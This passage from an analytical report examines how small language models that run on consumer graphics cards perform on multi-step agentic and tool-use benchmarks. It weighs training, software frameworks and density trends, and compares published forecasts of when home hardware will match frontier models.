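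Their own scores only partly support that number. The two models with fewer than a billion parameters completed 4% and 10% of the tasks, and Qwen3 1.7B completed 28%. But Qwen3.5 2B completed 63%, slightly more than Gemma 3 27B at 57%. Each model tried each task only once, so the six-point difference may be due to chance. Still, a model with 2 billion parameters could clearly do much of this work.

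### Long tasks without a sharp threshold

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that use 121 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The researchers first had an agent solve each task with the live tools, then replayed the tools' recorded responses so that every model faced the same conditions. A model passed a task only if it succeeded in all three attempts.

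| Tools the task needs in sequence | Average success |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 39% |
| 3 to 4 | 23% |
| 5 or more | 13% |

These averages cover all 24 models, large and small, so the decline comes from task length and does not show that small models hit a limit. In Mittal's tool-use test, the performance of both closed and open models collapsed by 16 steps.

The largest models that fit on a consumer card did well in the MCP tasks. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed 48.5% of them and Gemma 4 31B passed 42.5%, compared with 51.2% for the best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. However, the comparison left out the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, though it included smaller closed models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers also ran the open models on an H100, a data-center GPU with enough memory for weights that a home user would have to compress.

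All the absolute scores are probably too low, because the scoring program rejects valid solutions that are not in the recorded run. Human reviewers of one open-weight model's results would have passed half of the attempts that the program failed.

Testing models at a single task length can make a gradual decline in reliability look like a size threshold. Only six of Siraj and Barbati's 15 models completed any 50-step tools task, and the smallest of the six had 8 billion parameters. However, Ministral 3 3B got 95.1% of its steps right, so it should complete 50 steps in about 8% of runs. With only 15 runs, the chance that all of them fail is more than a quarter. In the easier order task, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed some 50-step runs.

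Even without a sharp threshold, the smallest model worth using gets larger as tasks get longer. Siraj and Barbati measured how much electricity the graphics card used per completed task, including failed attempts. In the tools task, the most efficient model had the following size:

| Task length | Most efficient model |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 steps | 1 billion parameters |
| 5 to about 20 steps | 1.7 billion |
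| About 20 to 30 steps | 3 billion |
| About 30 to 50 or 60 steps | 8 billion |
| Longer | 27 billion |

The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so the data cannot show where a larger one would become worthwhile. The most efficient size also depends on the task. In the order task, a 3-billion-parameter model remained the most efficient up to roughly 100 steps.

### How much the software matters

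The program around the model accounts for part of any current minimum size. Ministral 3 8B failed one of the AgentFloor planning tasks in all five runs. It had called the right tools, but then wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of calling the tool for submitting decisions. After Karmakar and Chatterjee added an instruction to call that tool, it succeeded in all five. The instruction did not help the four other models they tried, which had failed earlier in the task.

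Sensible instructions can also hurt performance. Telling models to plan first, then act, then submit lowered the scores of all four models in that test by 5 to 33 points. Ministral 3 8B lost the most because it often wrote a careful plan and never carried it out.

In *EFFGEN*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026) designed an agent framework for small models that shortens prompts, describes tools in a fixed format and splits up complex requests. They compared it with three existing frameworks and with the models on their own across 13 benchmarks. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5 models.

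| Parameters | Best alternative | With the new framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 34% | 47% |
| 3 billion | 44% | 57% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 63% |
| 14 billion | 59% | 66% |
| 32 billion | 65% | 71% |

With every model except the largest (the table has nothing larger to compare it with), the new framework scored higher than the best alternative did with a model about twice as large. Better software therefore helped about as much as doubling the number of parameters. Shorter, clearer prompts helped the smallest model most. Removing them lowered its score by 11 points, compared with only about two for the largest model.

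Most of the 13 benchmarks test mathematics or memory, or use multiple-choice questions, so the average is a weak guide to how well a model works as an agent. GAIA is closer to agentic work because its questions require several tools. With the new framework, scores on GAIA rose from 9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 28% at 32 billion. Size still mattered after the software improved, although the scores suggest a sample of only 32 questions, of which the smaller model answered three correctly and the larger model nine.

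### How training moves the threshold

Among models of similar age, the quality of training for tool use can matter more than a large difference in size. In Agostino and D'Souza's test, Qwen3 4B completed 73% of the tasks, 16 percentage points more than Gemma 3 27B. The researchers attribute the gap to training for tool use. The six-minute limit per task may also have lowered the larger model's score, since it runs more slowly on home hardware.

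Qwen3.5 4B, released in 2026, passed 27% of the MCP tasks. The six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, passed between 10% and 22%. The best of those six, Qwen3 8B, is twice the size of Qwen3.5 4B and came out less than a year before it, which implies that density for this kind of work doubled at least once in under a year.

In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best controlled evidence because they compare models of the same size before and after training. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The much larger Qwen3-235B generated the tasks, simulated the customers and tools, and graded the results.

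Practice on tasks with a single correct path soon stopped helping, so the researchers added branches to the tasks after each round. For example, a flight might be sold out, and the agent would have to look for a train. Some simulated customers tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule.

| Model | Average on seven tool-use tests | Telecom customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 7.9% |
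| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 27.6% |
| AgenticQwen-8B | 47.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.0% | 53.2% |

Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters, or two doublings, raised the average by 12 points. Training raised it by almost 24 points without changing the model's size. If each doubling adds about six points, training raised the average as much as nearly four doublings would. Someone who tested only the original Qwen3 models could have wrongly concluded that 8 billion parameters were too few for telecom customer service.

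Other models may not gain four doublings. In this case, the training tasks resembled the tests, and the comparison models ran without reasoning. After three rounds, the small model performed nearly as well as the large model that had created its training data, and Lyu and colleagues expected little improvement from further rounds. This method can keep producing gains only if the large models that create the training data also improve.

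The advantage of training was also smaller on research tasks. In the company's own agent system, AgenticQwen-8B answered 42% of GAIA questions, compared with 49% for Qwen3-235B. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the small model's context limit of 40,000 tokens, which is too short for many web pages. Developers can raise that limit without adding parameters.

### Specialists and general agents

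Much smaller models can succeed if they have only one job. Jhandi, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling*, took a model with 350 million parameters that Meta had released in 2022. They trained it on 187,542 examples from ToolBench, a collection of requests that require calls to online services. It then passed 77.55% of ToolBench's test requests, compared with 26% for ChatGPT and 30% for a specialist model with 7 billion parameters.

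This is weak evidence about agents in general. The training examples came from the same collection as the test, and the rival systems date from 2023. Another language model judged the answers without requiring the calls to run, so a well-formatted but useless call might have passed. Jhandi and colleagues warn that the model may not work with other tools.

*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with only 5 to 50 million parameters from scratch. Each agent works in one environment. It first learns to imitate successful runs by a much larger expert model, then improves through practice. For each environment, the table shows the result after practice with the better of two training methods.

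| Environment | Size of the agent | Agent's result | Expert | Expert's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text, with questions to the user | 5 million | 74.4% | Gemma 4 26B | 67.9% |
| Shopping in a store with 1,000 products | 10 million | 67.2% | Qwen2.5-7B, tuned for shopping | 70% |
| Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements | 5 million | 15.4 achievements | Qwen3.8-27B | 12 achievements |

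The household result is the most convincing because it comes from tasks the agent had not practiced, while the other two measure performance during training. Extra parameters did not reliably help in these small worlds. After imitation alone, the agents of all three sizes were nearly equal in Crafter, and in the household tasks the agent with 10 million parameters beat the one with 50 million, 67% to 41%.

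A 12.6-million-parameter version of the Crafter agent that plays from screen images averaged 18.5 achievements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 16.9 in a text version of the game. The small agent can only play Crafter, and it had trained for 50 million decisions, or 19 months at one decision per second.

These results show that multi-step tasks do not inherently require billions of parameters. An agent with 5 million parameters can ask a useful question, remember the answer and act on it. But the household tasks always come from the same six types, and the agent picks its physical actions from a list of valid commands. A general agent has to handle requests, tools and errors that nobody anticipated in training.

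One could try to build a general agent out of specialists. A card that holds 40 billion parameters has room for 4,000 agents with 10 million parameters each. But each agent would need training, with an expert to imitate and an environment to practice in, and something would have to choose the right agent for each request. The collection would be useless for any request that matched none of them.

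The MCP results show that specialization can transfer poorly. Three of the six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (xLAM-2, ToolACE-2 and Hammer 2.1) are specialized for tool calling, and all three scored below the general-purpose Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Hammer 2.1 passed 10% of the tasks, less than half as many as Qwen2.5 7B. Even tool calling was apparently too broad a specialty for these models once the tools and tasks differed from those in their training.

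Specialist models are therefore good evidence of which single jobs a small model can learn. The minimum size for a general agent is much higher, judging by models that were not trained specifically for the test.

### Whether the smallest models improve more slowly

There is little evidence on a slowdown size because few agentic benchmarks have tested several generations of models at the same size. Agostino and D'Souza's scores allow one rough comparison, between Alibaba's Qwen3 models from 2025 and the Qwen3.5 models that followed within a year. The last column divides the newer model's odds of success by the older one's.

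| Qwen3 size and score | Qwen3.5 size and score | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion: 4% | 0.8 billion: 10% | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 billion: 28% | 2 billion: 63% | 4.3 times |
| 4 billion: 73% | 4 billion: 58% | 0.5 times |
| 8 billion: 65% | 9 billion: 78% | 1.9 times |
| 30 billion: 81% | 35 billion: 88% | 1.7 times |

The smallest models improved at least as much as the largest ones. But the results are noisy, as the apparent decline at 4 billion parameters suggests, and most of the newer models are slightly larger than the older ones. In AgentFloor, Qwen3.5 2B succeeded on 80% of two-call chains, compared with 40% for Qwen3 1.7B, and on 40% of tasks that require choosing the next step, compared with 9%. Both models failed every long planning task, and the newer one was worse at following instructions without tools, scoring 44% compared with 76%.

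In Siraj and Barbati's tools task, the gain from Llama to Ministral models was slightly smaller at 3 billion parameters than at 8 billion, which is weak evidence the other way. That difference is also well within the error. Two generations are too few to distinguish a slower trend from one disappointing release, so there is not yet good reason to assume slower growth for small models in a projection, or to rule it out.

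### Whether any threshold exceeds a consumer card

The table compares the smallest successful models by type of task. The targets differ because the benchmarks differ, and a small model's success is less impressive when the target is lower.

| Task | Target | Smallest successful model | Special training for the task | Date of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text | 70% | 5 million parameters | Yes | November 2026 |
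| ToolBench requests | 70% | 350 million | Yes | December 2025 |
| One tool call | 80% | 3 billion | No | May 2026 |
| Chain of two tool calls | 70% | 2 billion | No | May 2026 |
| Mixed work with files, web and other agents | 60% | 2 billion | No | March 2026 |
| Same mixed work | 75% | 9 billion | No | March 2026 |
| Telecom customer service | 50% | 8 billion | Yes, on similar tasks | April 2026 |
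| Running total over 50 steps | 90% | 8 billion | No | Late 2026 |
| MCP tasks, three successes out of three | 40% | 31 billion | No | July 2026 |
| Long planning under constraints | 60% | None, including GPT-5 | No | May 2026 |

None of these studies found a task that larger models do reliably and that every model of up to 40 billion parameters fails. The MCP tasks come closest, but Kamiński and colleagues tested no open-weight model between 8 and 31 billion parameters, so the smallest model that can currently score 40% could be anywhere in that range. A 32 GB card can hold the 31-billion-parameter model quantized to four bits. On Agostino and D'Souza's mixed tasks, the best small model (35 billion parameters) completed 88%, and the leading closed models they tested scored above 90%.

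The benchmarks don't rule out a minimum size for longer tasks. AgentFloor's hardest tasks take about ten tool calls, and the average MCP task in the full collection needs a chain of about five. In the vending machine simulation, Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, made less than 3% as much money as the best model. This gap could mean that the small model is below a current minimum size for such work, or only that its errors accumulated over a very long task.

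To test for a minimum size, researchers would have to run similarly trained models with roughly 8, 30, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters on tasks of several hundred steps. If only the models above 40 billion parameters succeeded, the current minimum would be too large for a consumer card. Repeating the test on new models for several years would show whether the minimum was falling.

A much lower threshold matters for most owners of gaming computers, because an 8 GB card fits only about 8 billion parameters. Models of that size can handle simple tool calls and perhaps, after special training, customer service, but the general models that did best on the mixed and MCP tasks had 30 billion parameters or more.

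## Published forecasts and the assumptions they rest on

Several writers have published dates by which they expect a model running on a home computer to match the best models of mid-2026. The usual targets are Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and Claude Mythos, a less widely available model of the same class. None of these forecasts uses a measured trend in long agentic tasks.

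### Dates for a Fable-level model at home

Saagar Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* (June 2026) extrapolates scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for computers with different amounts of memory. It projects that a MacBook Air with 16 GB will run a model at Fable 5's level by early 2029. Pateder assumes that open models stay about four months behind the frontier and that laptops do not improve, which makes the date conservative. That date is for equal benchmark scores, but Pateder expects equal performance in real use 6 to 12 months later, which is the better date for anyone who needs a dependable agent.

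In July 2026, the blogger solresol forecast that a Mythos-class model would run on a consumer GPU in 2028, or perhaps 2029. The forecast adds two lags: 4 to 8 months for open models to match the frontier, and another 10 to 20 for models that fit on consumer GPUs, for a total of 14 to 28 months. The first lag comes from Epoch AI and AISI, but solresol gives no measurements for the second. Counting from April 2026, when Mythos appeared, would give an earlier range, but solresol apparently counts from the end of 2026, when ordinary frontier models catch up with Mythos. Solresol also expects home computers to gain the frontier's features on this schedule, but its dependability "rather later."

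Yuchen Jin's forecast is the earliest. In the August 2026 post that Hesam shared, Jin predicted that a gaming PC would run "Fable 5-class intelligence locally at decent speed" by the end of 2027. Jin based this on the size and speed of the models gaming PCs could run in 2024 and 2026, which are weak evidence of how capable those models were. The 2026 example also relied on offloading most of the model to ordinary memory.

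Jin's condition about speed matters. Dominguez (2026) describes a project that ran Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. The model generated 0.3 tokens a second, so an agent would need almost an hour for each 1,000-token step.

Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the source of the earlier laptop comparison, forecasts a score rather than a matching model. It treats the rise from 10 to 47 as one doubling every 10.7 months and extrapolates this to about 75 by May 2027. But another year at that rate would give 102, which is impossible if the index runs from 0 to 100. Doubling times make little sense for such a scale because growth has to slow as scores approach the maximum.

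Research groups have mostly published estimates of how far models that run on consumer GPUs lag behind frontier models, rather than dates for specific capabilities. If Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months held for Fable 5, a model running on a consumer GPU would match it between December 2026 and June 2027. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, does not help with this forecast because it leaves out open models. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* criticizes this omission.

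### The argument that small budgets catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives an economic reason to expect convergence. It compares a leading developer, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold each year, with a "meek" one who always spends $1,000. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold.

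Loss falls with effective compute C according to

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor of 1.7. As both developers approach the floor, the difference between their losses has to shrink. The table applies the formula starting in 2017, when the researchers estimate $1,000 was enough to train a leading model. The last column shows how long ago the leader had the meek developer's current loss.

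| Years since both were equal | Difference in loss | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | 0.20 (the peak) | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

Convergence in this model means that the difference in loss peaks after about three years and then almost disappears, even though the lag in time keeps growing by nearly six months a year.

The result holds only if the leader shares its algorithms, both developers train on the same kind of text, and loss reflects what users care about. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, which can teach skills beyond imitating human text. Developers now use both to train agents.

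A fixed training budget also differs from a fixed amount of memory, because the owner of a graphics card does not train the model, and a wealthy company may have spent heavily on training a small one. A second version of the argument fixes what a user pays per token, which is closer to fixing memory. The researchers estimate from falling prices that the effective model size such a user can afford grows ninefold a year, so the user soon catches up. But this version assumes that only the user on a budget benefits from efficiency gains, whereas growing density also improves frontier models.

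In the paper's data, the best models in a fixed price range were converging with the best overall on MMLU-Pro. Among models with a fixed number of parameters, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, though the researchers call these data inconclusive. The second comparison is more relevant here because a consumer GPU limits a model's parameter count, not its price.

### Why long tasks may not converge

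A small difference in loss can still mean a large difference in how long a task an agent can complete. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written a year later by members of the same group, addresses this objection. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, provided that more compute never lowers the score. On a measure without a limit, the gap normally closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

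Halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete, however small the error rate already is, so task length has no upper limit. The leading developer's error rate keeps falling faster than the other's, so its lead in task length keeps growing even as both developers approach 100% success on any fixed task.

The researchers illustrate this with METR's older trend, in which the length of tasks that frontier models complete with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months. The meek developer follows the same trend at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. The table uses the researchers' constants.

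| | Early 2028 | Early 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, frontier | 37 hours | 14,000 hours |
| Task length, fixed budget | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Success on a four-hour task, frontier | 87% | 99.9% |
| Success on a four-hour task, fixed budget | 41% | 92% |

On four-hour tasks, the gap shrinks from 47 to 8 percentage points, while the ratio of task lengths grows from 14 to more than 200. Fogelson and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. Frontier models have since improved faster than the seven-month trend.

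Which measure matters depends on the user. Someone who checks an agent's work every few hours will eventually notice little difference between the two models, but someone who wants to hand over the longest possible projects will always notice one. The growing lead may offer little protection against dangerous uses. If a task of fixed length is enough to cause serious harm, the date when models on home computers can complete it matters more than the size of the lead.

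### A dated scenario

A forecast from density needs a target of known size, which rules out Fable 5. The largest open-weight model is a better choice. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and both SemiAnalysis and Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, give its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. If small models currently have the same density as K3, a model with 40 billion parameters will match it after

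log2(2,800 / 40) ≈ 6.1 doublings of density

The table converts this into dates. The 48 GB card, rumored for early 2028, would hold a model with about 70 billion parameters. An 8 GB card holds one with about 8 billion.

| Density doubling time | 32 GB card | 48 GB card | 8 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | Mid-2028 | Early 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 7 months | Early 2030 | Late 2029 | Mid-2031 |
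| 12 months | Late 2032 | Late 2031 | Early 2035 |
| 16 months | Late 2034 | Late 2033 | Late 2037 |

A larger card brings the date forward by three months if density doubles every 3.5 months, but by almost ten months if it doubles every year. If the doubling time for agents is 13 to 14 months, the rough estimate derived earlier from Siraj and Barbati's tests, the date for a 32 GB card would fall in 2033.

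The scenario probably overstates the difference in size, because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same total size and uses about 104 billion parameters per token (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). If K3 uses about as many, it would be comparable to a dense model with 540 billion parameters by the square-root rule of thumb. Matching it would take 3.8 doublings instead of 6.1, which would move the first three dates for a 32 GB card to about September 2027, October 2028 and spring 2030.

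Knowledge of rare facts would take much longer. Li's regression implies that the number of rare facts a model stores per parameter doubles only every 35 months, which puts the date at about 2044, or 2033 at the optimistic end of the confidence interval. The dates in the table therefore assume a model that can look facts up.

If some tasks require a minimum model size, they could be delayed however fast density grows. Suppose a task required 100 billion parameters. At 0.54 bytes each (four bits plus scaling factors), the parameters would take up 54 GB, so the model would need a card with about 64 GB. If memory on top cards keeps growing at its 2020–2025 rate, doubling roughly every ten years, such a card would arrive around 2035. Offloading would make the task possible sooner, but at lower speed.

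A model that matches K3 may also still trail the best models available at the time. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a clearly better agent of the same size, only three months after K3's weights came out.

### Where the forecasts disagree

To put the forecasts in the same units, the table shows how fast density would have to double for each to come true, assuming Fable 5 is equivalent to a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Fable 5's real size is unknown, so the comparison between rows is more reliable than the absolute figures. The MacBook is assumed to have room for 16 billion parameters after other programs take a quarter of its memory.

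| Forecast | Parameters on the computer | Months after June 2026 | Density doubling time required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's lag, applied to Fable 5 | 40 billion | 6–12 | 1–2 months |
| Jin, whole model in VRAM | 40 billion | 19 | 3.1 months |
| Jin, with offloading | 284 billion | 19 | 5.7 months |
| solresol, mid-2028 to mid-2029 | 40 billion | 25–37 | 4–6 months |
| Pateder, benchmark scores | 16 billion | 32 | 4.3 months |
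| Pateder, real use | 16 billion | 38–44 | 5–6 months |

Most of the one-year gap between Jin's and Pateder's forecasts comes from their different hardware assumptions. Jin's gaming PC may have more than ten times as much room for parameters as Pateder's laptop. If Jin meant a model that fits entirely in VRAM, his forecast requires faster growth than even the densing law predicts.

All three forecasters implicitly assume that density doubles at least every six months or so. If it doubled only once a year on agentic tasks, their dates would all be years too early. Epoch AI's lag implies a doubling time so short that the assumed difference in size must be too large or the benchmarks must overstate the ability of small models. Both are probably true to some extent.

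### How earlier forecasts turned out

Engineered Intelligence's *When Can You Run Claude Code Overnight, On Your Own Hardware?* (February 2026) predicted that the best local coding model with about 32 billion parameters, running on a Mac Mini with 64 GB of memory, would reach the level of GPT-5.1 by August 2026 and of Claude Opus 4.5 by February 2027. Both of those models came out in November 2025. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, was five or six months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. On that measure, the first prediction came true and the second probably came true half a year early. It is much less clear whether Qwen3.8-27B can code unattended overnight, which was the question in the title.

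Epoch AI's lag has also held up on benchmarks. It implied that between February and August 2026, a model running on a consumer GPU would match GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Qwen3.5-27B had matched GPT-5's medium setting by April 2026.

Calculations from parameter counts, like the scenario above, have underestimated how quickly smaller models match larger ones on benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B came within one point of GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size, about two months after GLM-5.2's release. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, that should have taken 17 months. Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, came out two days apart in April 2026 and scored 46 and 47. In December 2024, Willison ran Llama 3.3 70B on a laptop. Meta described it as similar to Llama 3.1 405B, released that July. Under the scenario, this would have taken nine months, but it took less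 than five.

These cases suggest that models running on home computers could match K3's benchmark scores well before mid-2028. They are weaker evidence about agentic capability, because models with equal scores can differ widely in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 57.9%, but it ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, which rates models by what happens in real users' sessions, including complaints, corrections and failed commands. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* similarly argued in April 2026 that open models had kept pace on key benchmarks but could not yet match the best closed models at working robustly as agents in varied situations.

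### Events that could break the trends

AI systems that speed up AI research could bring all the dates forward. If density doubled every seven months until July 2027 and every 3.5 months after that, a 32 GB card would match K3 in November 2028 instead of early 2030. The lag behind the frontier might still grow, because the leading labs would be the first to have the best AI systems for research. Fogelson and colleagues point out that these labs can also keep new methods secret. Small open models would then improve only as fast as their developers could rediscover those methods.

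The trends also depend on a few companies continuing to give small models away. In Hugging Face's May 2026 comparison, the best model with up to 40 billion parameters was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 46. Without Alibaba's models, the best would have been Google's Gemma 4 31B, which scored 39. The best laptop score had risen by 14 points in the previous seven months, so losing Alibaba's models would have set home users back by three to four months. If every developer stopped releasing small models, people could still use and fine-tune the existing ones, but most of the growth in density would end.

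Commercial reasons for releasing weights are stronger for some model sizes than for others. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Releasing the weights lets other companies serve those customers. A developer gains less this way from a model that people run at home for free.

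Governments could restrict releases too. In an August industry letter, Microsoft (2026) argued against prohibiting open weights but acknowledged that developers lose control of a model once they release it. A ban would probably cover large models with dangerous abilities first, but it could extend to small models as they became more capable.

Small models would improve more slowly if limits on distillation kept developers from training them on a stronger model's outputs. When Anthropic first released Fable 5, it silently switched users to a weaker model if their requests looked like attempts at distillation, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. After complaints, Anthropic kept the safeguard but made it visible. The next day, June 12, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos because of an unrelated security problem,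 and Anthropic withdrew both. Fable 5 was available again by July, but the episode showed how quickly foreign developers could lose access to a frontier model.

Limits on distillation might have only a modest effect on models that run on home computers. Interconnects doubts that distillation explains much of open models' success on benchmarks, and small models can also learn from large open ones. In the AgenticQwen experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model came close to the level of Alibaba's own 235-billion-parameter model after training on tasks that the larger model generated. K3's weights are also public, so anyone with enough hardware can now use it to train small models. Limits on distillation would therefore probably widen the gap between closed and open models more than the gap between large and small open models.
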